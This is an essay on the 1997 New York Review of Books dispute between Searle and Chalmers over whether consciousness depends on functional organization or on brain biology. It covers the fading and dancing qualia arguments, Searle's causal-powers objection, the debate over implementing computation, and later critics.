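# Searle versus Chalmers in the New York Review of Books, 1997

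## The 1997 exchange and the terms of the dispute

In the spring of 1997 the American philosopher John Searle and the Australian philosopher David Chalmers argued in the New York Review of Books about which feature of the brain produces consciousness. Both thought consciousness was real and could not be reduced to something else. Chalmers thought it came from the pattern of causes and effects among the brain's parts, which a machine might share, while Searle thought it came from the brain's specific biology. The argument began with Searle's review of Chalmers's first book, *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and ran to four texts.

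### The two philosophers and the four texts

Searle was 64 and had taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1959. He made his name in the philosophy of language with a theory of speech acts (promising, ordering and the other things people do by talking). Outside philosophy he was better known for a 1980 thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a computer program that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those slipped under the door. The people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer cannot gain real understanding just by running a program.

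Chalmers was 30 and an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He had studied mathematics before taking a doctorate at Indiana University under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and his thesis became *The Conscious Mind*. Horgan recounts in *How Dave Chalmers Invented the “Hard Problem”* that Chalmers began in the early 1990s to separate consciousness from functions such as perception and self-monitoring. He called the functions the easy part and consciousness "the hard problem", and the name caught on after he used it in a talk in Tucson in 1994.

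The magazine printed Searle's review, *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), on 6 March. Searle had been reviewing books on consciousness there since 1995, including works by Francis Crick, Roger Penrose and Daniel Dennett. Chalmers (1997) answered in a letter published on 15 May, and Searle's reply in the same issue ended the exchange in print. Chalmers then posted a longer response on his website. It addresses Searle's reply in nine numbered points and adds some remarks on the original review that he had no room for in the letter.

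The New York Review also published the exchange that year in Searle's book *The mystery of consciousness* (1997). Searle added an opening and a closing chapter on his own view. In the preface, partly reproduced in Serendip's *Mystery of Consciousness* (1999), he wrote that he had expanded and revised some of the essays, but did not say there which ones. Anthony Freeman, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education's *Minding mindlessness* (1998), mentioned "further rejoinders" from Searle printed after his opponents' replies. These could include Searle's reply of 15 May, so the phrase is weak evidence that he wrote anything new against Chalmers for the book. The magazine texts are the safer record of what each man was answering.

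The two met again in 1999 on a television roundtable that Kuhn (2025) recalls in *John Searle (1932-2025)*. Searle died on 17 September 2025, aged 93.

### From behaviourism to functionalism

Much of the review is a history of materialist theories of mind, whose defenders want to describe the mind without adding anything to the physical world. Searle found functionalism, which Chalmers wanted to keep in a modified form, so implausible that he thought only the failures of earlier theories could explain its appeal.

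Searle starts with behaviourism, which he credits to Gilbert Ryle and Carl Hempel. Behaviourists hold that a mental state is just a pattern of behaviour and dispositions to behave. Believing that it is raining, for example, consists of putting on a raincoat, carrying an umbrella when going out, and so on, all understood as mere bodily movement. One problem is that everyone can tell a pain from the wincing that goes with it. Another is that the belief seems to cause the umbrella-carrying, which it can hardly do if the two are the same thing. The analysis is also circular, because explaining a belief in terms of behaviour requires mentioning desires, which in turn can't be explained without mentioning beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry, and that desire will lead him to take one only if he believes that umbrellas keep people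 dry.

The identity theory of J.J.C. Smart and others came next. It held that mental states are states of the brain. This restores their causal role, since a brain state can move an arm. But it doesn't explain what makes some brain states mental and others not, and it seems too restrictive. A creature from another solar system might have a mind despite a quite different chemistry, and perhaps a computer could have one too.

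Functionalists such as Hilary Putnam and David Lewis agreed that mental states are physical states but gave a different account of what makes them mental. Searle explains the idea with clocks and carburetors. A carburetor is defined by its function of mixing air and fuel, and it can be made of anything that does the job. Similarly, the belief that it is raining is whatever state results from looking out of the window at the rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads a person to pick up an umbrella. Mentioning desire is no longer a problem, because functionalists can define beliefs and desires together, by their places in a single network of causes. Even green slime in a Martian could be a belief about the weather if it occupied the right place in that network.

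In philosophy, a system's *functional organization* is the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. A brass carburetor and a plastic one can share a functional organization. Many people came to think that a brain and a computer can too, since a program seems to specify such a pattern. Searle calls the extreme version of this view "Strong Artificial Intelligence", on which the mind is a program and the brain is the computer running it.

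Functionalism is at least a plausible theory of belief, but pain is harder for it to explain. On the common-sense view, when Searle hits his thumb with a hammer, he has an unpleasant feeling, and processes in his nervous system cause it. On Searle's account, the functionalist has to deny both claims. Pain becomes a position in the causal pattern between the injury and the yell, and the brain state in that position is the pain rather than its cause. This description leaves out how the thumb feels. Philosophers use the term *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as the throbbing of the thumb or the look of red.

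Searle's history is partisan. He says materialists have a hidden agenda of getting rid of the mind, but many functionalists would answer that they are explaining what pain is, not getting rid of it. Still, functionalism does have difficulty accounting for consciousness, and Searle thought philosophers therefore had to give up one or the other. Thomas Nagel gave up functionalism and, in Searle's view, Dennett gave up consciousness, while Chalmers refused to give up either.

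### The vocabulary

Chalmers's reasons for declining depend on a distinction between two kinds of possibility. Something is *logically possible* if it involves no contradiction, and *naturally possible* if the actual laws of nature allow it (Chalmers sometimes writes "empirically" for "naturally"). A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible but naturally impossible. Chalmers holds that the same is true of a *zombie*, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie copy of Searle would yell "Ouch!" when it hit its thumb but feel nothing. From the logical possibility of zombies Chalmers infers *property dualism*, the view that conscious properties are nonphysical, even if they belong to physical things. On this view, Searle is a single thing with both physical properties, such as his weight, and nonphysical ones, such as his pain.

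If the physical facts alone do not determine who is conscious, something else must connect them to consciousness, and Chalmers looks for laws of nature that do so. His main candidate is *organizational invariance*, the principle that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. A *functional isomorph* of a system has the same functional organization, in enough detail to fix its behavioural dispositions, and is in corresponding states. A robot would be a functional isomorph of Chalmers if a silicon chip did the job of each of his neurons and each chip were in a state corresponding to its neuron's. On this principle, if Chalmers sees red when he looks at a ripe tomato, the robot has the same experience of red.

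Chalmers calls the resulting position *nonreductive functionalism*. It holds that functional organization gives rise to consciousness by a law of nature but is not the same thing as consciousness. In the actual world, the robot's organization gives it an experience of red, but in a world with different laws the same robot might experience nothing. Much of the dispute concerns this distinction between giving rise to consciousness and being identical to it. In his May reply Searle defined functionalism as the view that mental states consist in functional states, and Chalmers pointed out that functionalism in that sense obviously contradicts property dualism. His own claim is weaker. Most property dualists, he noted, already think that two creatures with identical brains will have identical experiences, but they do not conclude that an experience is a brain state. Chalmers likewise thinks that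 two creatures with the same functional organization will have the same experiences, but not that an experience is a functional state.

Two further terms come from the more speculative part of the book. The *double-aspect principle* is Chalmers's tentative proposal that some or all physically realized information also has an experiential aspect. If the principle covers all information, a thermostat with three information states has three corresponding, extremely simple experiences. *Panpsychism* is the view that some degree of consciousness is found everywhere in nature, in electrons as well as in dogs.

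Searle's *biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness is a higher-level biological feature of the brain, caused by neurobiological processes. He most often compares it to digestion, which a stomach does and nobody regards as an extra ingredient of the universe. He uses *causal powers* to mean whatever capacities of the brain suffice to produce consciousness; a general anaesthetic presumably suspends them. He calls a thing *observer-relative* if it exists only because a conscious observer interprets or uses something in a certain way. He says that tree rings are information about a tree's age only to someone who can read them, and that computation is observer-relative too.

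Searle says that consciousness exists only when someone experiences it, yet he also counts it among the real features of the world that exist independently of observers, rather than as something observer-relative. Freeman, reviewing for Times Higher Education, called this trying to have it both ways. The two claims seem compatible, though, since a headache can exist only if someone has it, but nobody else needs to interpret it as a headache.

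### Where they agree and where they part

Searle and Chalmers agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Searle praised the opening of *The Conscious Mind*, in which Chalmers insists on taking consciousness seriously and argues that it is irreducible. Searle wrote that the arguments there develop ones that he and others had already used. However, Chalmers thinks irreducibility leads straight to property dualism, but Searle replied that irreducibility by itself does not prove property dualism.

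They also agree that brains cause consciousness. Searle treats this as the fact that every theory must be consistent with. Chalmers readily accepts it but says it settles almost nothing, because it doesn't establish that only brains cause consciousness or which properties of the brain are responsible.

Searle did not think that only brains could cause consciousness. His Chinese Room argument is about the narrower question of what a computer gets from running a program, although Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) summarised it as showing that AI could never be conscious. In the review, Searle allowed that someone might build an artificial brain from silicon chips or even vacuum tubes. In May he asked why, if engineers can make an artificial heart that pumps blood, they could not make an artificial brain that causes consciousness. Chalmers does not dispute any of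 this.

Chalmers holds that a machine that reproduces the brain's functional organization in enough detail will be conscious, whatever it is made of. Searle argues that to be conscious, the machine must also have causal powers equal to those by which the brain's biology produces consciousness, and that the right organization does not guarantee those powers.

In the review Searle also attacked the consequences that he thought Chalmers had let himself in for. He listed four, in ascending order of implausibility:

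1. Mental words such as "pain" and "belief" each have two meanings, one for a functional state and one for a conscious state.
2. Consciousness is irrelevant to explaining anyone's behaviour.
3. It is irrelevant even to explaining what people say about their own consciousness, such as "I am in pain".
4. Everything is conscious, including thermostats, rocks and electrons.

These are Searle's formulations. Chalmers objected to several, most of all the fourth, because he described himself as agnostic about panpsychism.

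Neither man was polite. Searle wrote that Chalmers had bitten so many bullets that "this book consumes an entire arsenal". Chalmers complained of "mistakes, misrepresentations, and gut feelings", and counted at least ten places where Searle had repeated that the brain causes consciousness. His more substantial complaint was that he could not recognise his case for nonreductive functionalism, which takes up the seventh chapter of his book, in the trivial argument that Searle had attributed to him and then rebutted.

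## Chalmers: a silicon copy of a brain's organization would be conscious

Chalmers's argument, which he could not recognise in Searle's review, is a thought experiment about replacing neurons with silicon chips. He set it out two years before the review in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995), and chapter 7 of his book gives much the same version.

Chalmers concludes that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences, a principle he calls organizational invariance. Specifying a functional organization means saying how many components there are, how many states each can be in, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those present states. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons probably gives enough detail. He requires isomorphs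 to be in corresponding states because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as one without sharing his experiences.

The principle is conditional and concerns only natural possibility. It could be true even if no chip could do a neuron's job and there were therefore no silicon isomorphs of people. Chalmers does not claim to prove it. He offers the thought experiments to show that the consequences of denying it are harder to accept than one might expect.

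### Fading qualia

Suppose the principle is false, and there could be a silicon isomorph of a conscious man that experiences nothing. Call the man Dave, as later writers on the argument do, and the isomorph Robot. Chalmers imagines a series of cases between them. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same local job, using transducers to turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then they replace the neuron next to it and remove the transducers between the two chips, which can connect digitally. They continue until no neurons are left and Dave has become, in effect, a copy of Robot. Every case in the series has Dave's functional organization, so each behaves just as Dave would.

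Dave is at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans. He has a throbbing headache and sees bright red and yellow uniforms. If Robot experiences nothing in the same situation, then consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade away somewhere in the series between them.

If consciousness vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron wipes out a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back restores it. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. He says that in every known fundamental law, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and that any particular cut-off, such as 50 percent silicon, would be arbitrary. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), agrees with him on this point but rejects his conclusion. Block says that brains do everything through ensembles of neurons, and that he knows of no accepted model of any brain process in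 which destroying one neuron has massive effects.

If consciousness fades, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has much poorer experience than Dave. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge. But he has Dave's organization, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. If judging is a matter of how a system functions, he also judges that the uniforms look vivid. Joe is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, even though he is conscious, rational and paying attention.

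Chalmers thinks this is implausible too. In familiar cases where experience is reduced, functioning differs as well. People who are dropping off to sleep don't believe they are wide awake, and a dog, whose colour experience is poorer than ours, is also worse at telling colours apart. He concludes that it is more reasonable to think nothing fades during the surgery, which would make Joe's and Robot's experience as rich as Dave's.

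This resembles the ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, which implies that even a single grain is a heap. Chalmers says his argument is different because it allows for a continuum between consciousness and its absence. He objects only to what Joe would have to be like.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the argument works, Robot might see blue where Dave sees red. The people in between could then see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was. Chalmers uses a second thought experiment to rule this out. He divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so experience must differ noticeably between two neighbouring stages, even though at most a tenth of the brain differs between them. He then imagines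 building the silicon circuit that distinguishes them and installing it in the less altered brain as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the apple on the desk look blue, then red again. The subject is staring at the apple but notices nothing, because his organization is the same whichever circuit is running.

Chalmers says the experiment would be pointless to perform, since we know that the subject would report a constant red. But the set-up guarantees that report whether or not the subject's experience changes, so the report can't be evidence that the experience stays the same. The argument depends on the assumption that an attentive, rational person would notice such a change. Chalmers acknowledges that it also leaves some small gaps. For example, two isomorphs might experience barely distinguishable shades of red.

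In 1995 Chalmers found the dancing qualia argument more convincing than the fading qualia argument, even against the possibility that Robot experiences nothing. By 2010 he thought fading qualia was the stronger argument, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025).

### The population of China

Neither argument depends on silicon. In the 1970s Block imagined the people of China organized so that each did the job of one neuron, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers replaces Dave's neurons one by one with tiny people, or with people of normal size outside the body who have radio connections to it. If the final network is not conscious, some half-neuron, half-human Joe must be wrong about his experience. Chalmers then lets the people take on more than one task each, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person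 does all the work. This is close to Searle's Chinese Room. Chalmers thinks that such a system would have experiences, though they would not belong to the person doing the work.

Chalmers admits that a conscious population is counterintuitive, but says that consciousness in a hundred billion neurons would seem just as unlikely if we did not know that it happens. That is a fair reply to someone relying on intuition alone. But his argument also has to rely on something like intuition about Joe, and people who find a conscious population harder to believe in than a mistaken Joe can reasonably accept that Joe is mistaken and deny that the population is conscious.

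### Searle's objections

Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, replied by imagining a robot that has the organization needed to act as if it were conscious, but nothing like a brain structure sufficient to cause consciousness. This robot would have the organization without being conscious, and Searle says that Chalmers's argument only begs the question against this. But Searle's robot is the same case as Robot. Chalmers begins by supposing that Robot could exist and then asks about the cases between it and a person. If Searle means that the robot is conceivable, Chalmers agrees. If he means that the laws of nature allow it, he needs to explain what Joe is like, which he doesn't do in the review.

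Searle also brought up patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, some of whom are fully conscious but so completely paralysed that doctors think they are brain-dead. In March he said that their functional organization was "inappropriate" and that they were conscious anyway. Chalmers replied that his principle concerned beings that function identically, and that he had never called beings that function differently unconscious. In May Searle argued instead that the patients behave exactly like unconscious people and so have the same functional organization, yet differ from them in consciousness. Chalmers answered online that the patients share only their behaviour with unconscious people, since much goes on inside the patients' heads that does not go on in an unconscious person's. Chalmers is right, because Searle's own history of functionalism, in his March review, describes functional organization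 as including a sequence of internal causes and effects.

Searle's objection about the word "notice" is much better. Chalmers had argued that if consciousness could vary independently of organization, a subject's experience could change massively without the subject ever noticing. Searle replied that "notice" means only the noticing behaviour of a nonconscious functional organization. A person might consciously notice the change but be unable to show it. To rule that out, Chalmers would have to assume that conscious noticing always matches functional organization, which is part of what he is trying to prove.

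Searle had already described such a person in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As surgeons put more and more silicon into the patient's brain, his conscious experience shrinks, but his behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. So Searle's patient has true beliefs about his experience, but they have no effect on what he does.

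Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could carry those beliefs. When someone goes blind in the ordinary way, the rest of the brain receives different signals and responds to them. Here the chips send the remaining neurons the same signals the old neurons would have sent, so the remaining neurons do what they would have done if he could see. Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are panicking. He could say that a belief depends on the biology of the whole brain, so that the same pattern of activity amounts to "nice basketball game" in neurons and to horror in a mixture of neurons and silicon. Chalmers considers this and calls it arbitrary. It would also be odd coming from Searle, who thinks neurobiological processes cause conscious states, because his patient has acquired a new conscious state without any new neurobiological process. Searle didn't take up this reply in the review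 or in May.

The argument rests on two premises. One is that what people believe and notice depends on their functional organization, so Joe cannot secretly know better. The other is that a conscious being that reasons properly cannot be massively wrong about its own experience. Searle's examples of the robot and the paralysed patients challenge neither premise. His point about noticing does challenge the first, but the story he needs to support it is hard to believe. He would have done better to accept that Joe is mistaken and ask why that is a problem.

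### Is Joe's introspection working?

Block disputes Chalmers's claim that Joe suffers from no "functional pathology", meaning that nothing in him is malfunctioning. A normal experience of pink enables a person to judge that he is seeing something pink, but Joe's leads him to insist that he is seeing bright red. Block asks why that isn't a malfunction. Chalmers answers that Joe has the same organization as Dave, who is healthy. Block replies that this test covers only the pattern of causes, not whether Joe's judgments fit his experiences. A functionalist might accept that definition of malfunction, but it begs the question against anyone else.

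There are also real people who are badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients are blind but deny it. Chalmers had discussed blindness denial in 1995 and said these patients are not fully rational, whereas Joe is. Block uses a different disorder, in which people paralysed on one side claim to be moving an arm that they can see is still. He concedes that they are irrational in other ways (they fall over when they try to walk, because they don't know that a leg is paralysed). But he thinks perception and reasoning are separate enough for the connection between them to fail while the reasoning works well. Although these patients are not real-life examples of Joe, they make it harder to say that a case like his could not happen.

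Block's more important point is that Chalmers's evidence for his second premise comes only from ordinary brains. Those are the familiar cases in which, Chalmers says, conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately. Block's example is Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's theory that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. He doesn't take the theory very seriously, but he notes that Chalmers's argument would not refute it. Its defenders could say that our reports are accurate because microtubule activity causes them, and that Joe's are inaccurate because something else partly causes them. Block says the same about his own view that consciousness depends on our biology, perhaps on the brain's electrochemical character.

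Chalmers's partial answer was that the molecules in an ordinary brain constantly change in ways that make no functional difference. If such differences could alter experience without our noticing, our own qualia might be dancing all the time. This is a problem for anyone who thinks every detail of the brain's material matters, but less of one for Block, because a brain that swaps one molecule for another keeps its electrochemical character, while a brain made of chips doesn't.

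### Could consciousness vanish without fading?

Other critics have tried to avoid Joe altogether. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden disappearance with the mathematics of tipping points. As Mogensen explains it, they imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. H settles at a value where the right-hand side is zero. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the stable positive value of H falls only from 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, that value no longer exists and H drops to zero. So a tiny change in the number of neurons can extinguish a fairly vivid experience without any discontinuity in the underlying law.

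Mogensen points out that nothing suggests vividness follows such an equation. H also passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether this takes a millisecond or an hour. Chalmers made a similar point about nonlinear systems in 1995. Someone whose H is falling is in Joe's position, but only briefly, and a momentary mistake is easier to accept than a permanent one.

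Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more promising proposal that Joe is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. He starts from a biological theory on which Dave's experience at the game is a certain pattern of activity across his brain, in the way that water is H₂O. The overall pattern never changes during the surgery, but it eventually stops counting as *brain* activity, and there is no precise number of neurons it needs to count. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

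Similarly, halfway through the surgery it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience. He never sees tepid pink, so there is no stage at which we can truly say that he is conscious and mistaken. We also can't truly say of any one neuron that experience was there before its replacement and gone afterwards. Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious, but so does Robot, and Chalmers's premise about accurate introspection applies only to conscious beings.

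Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, one neuron would make the difference, and Mogensen has a separate reply. If someone wrote "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in ever fainter pencil, the writing would fade, but it would still describe the socks as brightly colored until there was no sentence left to read. Joe's experience might degrade in the same way, presenting the uniforms as bright red until it stops presenting anything.

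Mogensen also needs holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Without it, if the surgeons replace all the neurons that encode vision before touching any others, it may seem that Joe must then hear the crowd but see nothing, without realising it. If holism is true, his hearing cannot remain determinately conscious by itself while his sight drops out. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. Many who reject it do so because they think activity in one region of the brain can be conscious on its own, perhaps without the person being able to report it. If they are right, Chalmers's premise about introspection is already doubtful.

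I think Mogensen's reply succeeds as a defence of biological theories, since it lets their supporters deny organizational invariance without accepting that Joe is mistaken about his experience or that the law governing consciousness is arbitrary. It doesn't show that any of those theories is true. Searle would have trouble using this defence, because Mogensen lists him, along with Chalmers, among the philosophers who think there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

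### Language models

Organizational invariance applies only to systems with the same organization as a conscious one. A language model such as ChatGPT doesn't copy the organization of any brain, so the principle doesn't imply either that it is conscious or that it isn't. Settling that would require knowing which features of the brain's organization matter, and Chalmers said in 1995 that this was still an open question.

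His views on actual AI systems therefore rest on other grounds. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 percent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the abstract for a May 2026 lecture, Chalmers (2026) said that the models we talk to are at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". He thinks of each one as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the underlying model or the hardware. He can hold these views without saying that the models feel anything.

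*Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, a June 2026 newsletter by Will, Mitch and colleagues, summarises Chalmers's latest work on AI consciousness. He argues that no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that the evidence on both sides is currently weak. He proposes looking for a computational correlate of consciousness, much as brain scientists already look for neural correlates. But he warns that any correlate general enough to cover all systems is far more speculative than what we know about humans.

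## Searle: a conscious machine would need the brain's causal powers

Searle thought philosophers had made consciousness look stranger than it is. Biologists learned how digestion and photosynthesis work by studying the organisms that do them, and he saw no reason to treat consciousness differently. Asking whether a machine could be conscious would then be like asking whether a machine could photosynthesise, which we would answer by finding out what a leaf does and seeing whether the machine can do it too.

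### Brains as causes

Searle points to familiar evidence that particular brain processes cause consciousness. People lose consciousness when a general anaesthetic or a blow to the head interferes with those processes, and they wake when enough of the processes start up again. Living things with certain kinds of nervous system are also the only things we know to be conscious.

These undisputed facts don't favour Searle over Chalmers. An anaesthetic changes both the chemistry of neurons and which ones fire and when, so an anaesthetised patient differs from the same patient awake in both biology and functional state. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter would have to change the biology while keeping the organization fixed. But then, as with Chalmers's switch, the patient's reports wouldn't show which theory was right.

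Searle also offers an explanation of why experience and organization match so well in people. Chalmers treats the match as a basic principle and uses it to explain consciousness, which Searle thinks is backwards. In his example, "Hammer-Thumb-Pain-Ouch", experience matches organization because the pain is part of the causal sequence. Neurons cause the pain, and the pain makes him yell. If a machine got from the hammer to the yell through an unfelt state, there would be no match.

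This explains the match in people well, but it leaves open whether the unfelt route is possible. If a chip replaced the neurons that cause the pain and affected the rest of the brain exactly as they did, Searle would think the pain might be gone, because the chip might lack the neurons' power to cause it.

### The threshold argument

Searle argues that brains cause consciousness, so they have enough causal power to cross what he calls the threshold of consciousness. Anything else that causes consciousness must therefore have at least that much power. He compares this to building a diesel engine that will drive his car as fast as his gasoline engine does. The diesel can work differently, but it must produce at least as much power.

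Searle's argument allows that a silicon brain might be conscious, but only because of what its chips had the power to cause. Searle denies that running a program is enough, because a program specifies a series of steps but not the material that carries them out. The Chinese Room was his argument for this claim.

Chalmers replied in May that the "causal powers" turned out to be the powers to produce consciousness, which made the claim "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful". Searle himself had already called it a trivial consequence of what we know about nature. His comparison with a diesel engine makes the claim look more informative than it is. Engineers can measure an engine's power before they put it in a car, but nobody can measure a chip's power to cause consciousness without first knowing whether the chip causes it.

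That left open Chalmers's question of which of the brain's properties produce consciousness. His own answer was the brain's organization. If he is right, a silicon system with the same organization would have the causal powers that Searle requires for consciousness.

Digestion is a good example for Searle because organization clearly isn't enough for it, and Chalmers agrees. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and published in 2012, Chalmers imagines someone gradually replacing the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that keep the same causal pattern. Eventually the system would no longer break down food. Flying is similar, since an airplane keeps its organization when it lands. Chalmers thinks consciousness is different, based on his dancing qualia argument. He gives the same answer to people who say that a simulated mind is no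 more a mind than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. A hurricane needs wind and air, but if a mind needs only the right organization, then a simulation with that organization has a mind. The comparison with digestion therefore illustrates Searle's view but doesn't support it, because the two men disagree about whether consciousness is like digestion.

Searle replied to Chalmers's question that neurobiologists would have to find out. They would begin with things like synapses, peptides, ion channels and "40 Hertz", a rhythm of neural firing that some researchers had linked to consciousness. Later, he said, they might discover more general principles that would let them abstract away from the biology.

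This is sensible advice about where to start, and Searle didn't need a theory of his own to doubt Chalmers's. But the advice leaves open the possibility that the more general principles are about organization. Even a 40-hertz rhythm is a pattern rather than a material, and chips could presumably produce one. Searle needed a separate argument to rule out organization in advance, and he believed he had one.

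### Searle's wall

Searle argued that any specific function or piece of information is observer-relative. Without interpreters, he said, everything has some organization or other, so the notion of organization is empty. He had argued in 1990 that even his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word processor of the time.

If Searle were right about this, it would be a serious problem for the view that computation produces consciousness, because something that exists only under an interpretation can't make a pain hurt.

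Hilary Putnam, one of the functionalists in Searle's history, had by then turned against the computer version of the theory and given a more detailed argument of the same kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before attacking it. The argument starts with a simple automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so we can divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute states, s₁ to s₇. We then count the rock as being in A during s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and in B during s₂, s₄ and s₆. On this interpretation the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton would. The same method works for any finite-state automaton without inputs. So if running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, a rock would have a mind.

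Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go through the sequence. For a system to implement an automaton, being in the state corresponding to A must always cause it to go into the state corresponding to B. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because it might have done something else if the sun had come out at 12:03. The system must also have the right dispositions for all the automaton's states that never came up.

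He then points out that this isn't quite enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. It meets the stricter condition for every automaton without inputs, because each dial setting can stand for the start of a different sequence. Most objects probably contain something like each. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe minds, because they treat the state of a whole system as a single item, whereas a brain has many parts that affect one another. He turns instead to automata whose states have many components, and requires each component to correspond to a distinct region of the physical system.

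This makes false matches very unlikely. With 1,000 components that can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and from each of them the physical system must reliably go into the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and there is no reason to think that the states of Searle's wall meet the requirement.

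Chalmers admits that a system in which every part recorded the previous state of every other part would still count as implementing computations that it intuitively doesn't. With three parts, such a system would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in a hundred steps, so nobody will ever encounter one. But he thinks it shouldn't count even in principle, and he leaves open what condition would exclude it.

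In his online response, Chalmers answered the charge of emptiness by comparing organization with mass. Everything has mass, but the notion is still useful, because the sun's strong gravity depends on how much mass the sun has. Similarly, everything has some organization, but very few things have the organization of a brain. An observer can choose which of a system's many computations to talk about, but can't make the system perform one by choosing it. This seems to me a good reply to Searle, who didn't address Chalmers's account of implementation in either of his 1997 pieces.

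Bishop argued in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) for a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on a particular run. Chalmers can accept this and still deny that the system implements the automaton, because implementation also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. It is a little odd, though, that what someone feels now should depend on what her brain would have done in circumstances that never arose. This objection wouldn't help Searle much, because a causal power is also partly a matter of what would happen in other circumstances.

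Oron Shagrir argues that, on Chalmers's account and others like it, a single system could implement several complex automata at once and so have several minds. Chalmers had accepted something like this in 1996. He expected a powerful enough computer running two AI programs to have two minds, and suggested attributing each mind to the pair made up of the computer and one automaton. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. The cases make minds harder to count, but they don't make computation depend on an observer.

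Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, revives Searle's objection in terms of meaning. He argues that a voltage in a computer stands for a number, and the number for something in the world, only to someone who knows the code, which isn't in the computer. Conscious experience contains meaningful information about the world, so Worden concludes that a computer can't be conscious. He says the same of a brain that only computed, and infers that ours must do something else as well. The argument doesn't affect Chalmers's account, which deliberately leaves meaning out, because a system has its causal structure whether or not its states stand for anything. It is a bigger problem for theories on which consciousness depends on what a computation is about.

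Searle still relied on observer-relativity in 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so there is no real danger of superintelligent machines deciding to turn on us. This is a poor inference, because a machine that only behaves as if it wanted something can still do a lot of damage.

### Could chips do the work of neurons?

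The silicon brain that Searle and Chalmers argued about may be impossible to build. People who say that computers are made of the wrong stuff can mean either that silicon can't do what neurons do or that it could do the same things without producing any experience. Only the second claim conflicts with organizational invariance. Schwitzgebel (2026) separates the two claims in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and suggests reading Searle as making the second, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as making the first, and Block as exploring both.

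Schwitzgebel has fairly coarse functions in mind, such as long-term memory or picking out the edges of an object from a camera image. He thinks computers will probably match a frog at this level someday, and he points out that under most leading scientific proposals, consciousness requires things that computers could in principle do. But Chalmers's isomorph has to match a brain in much finer detail, and there are stronger doubts about whether that is possible.

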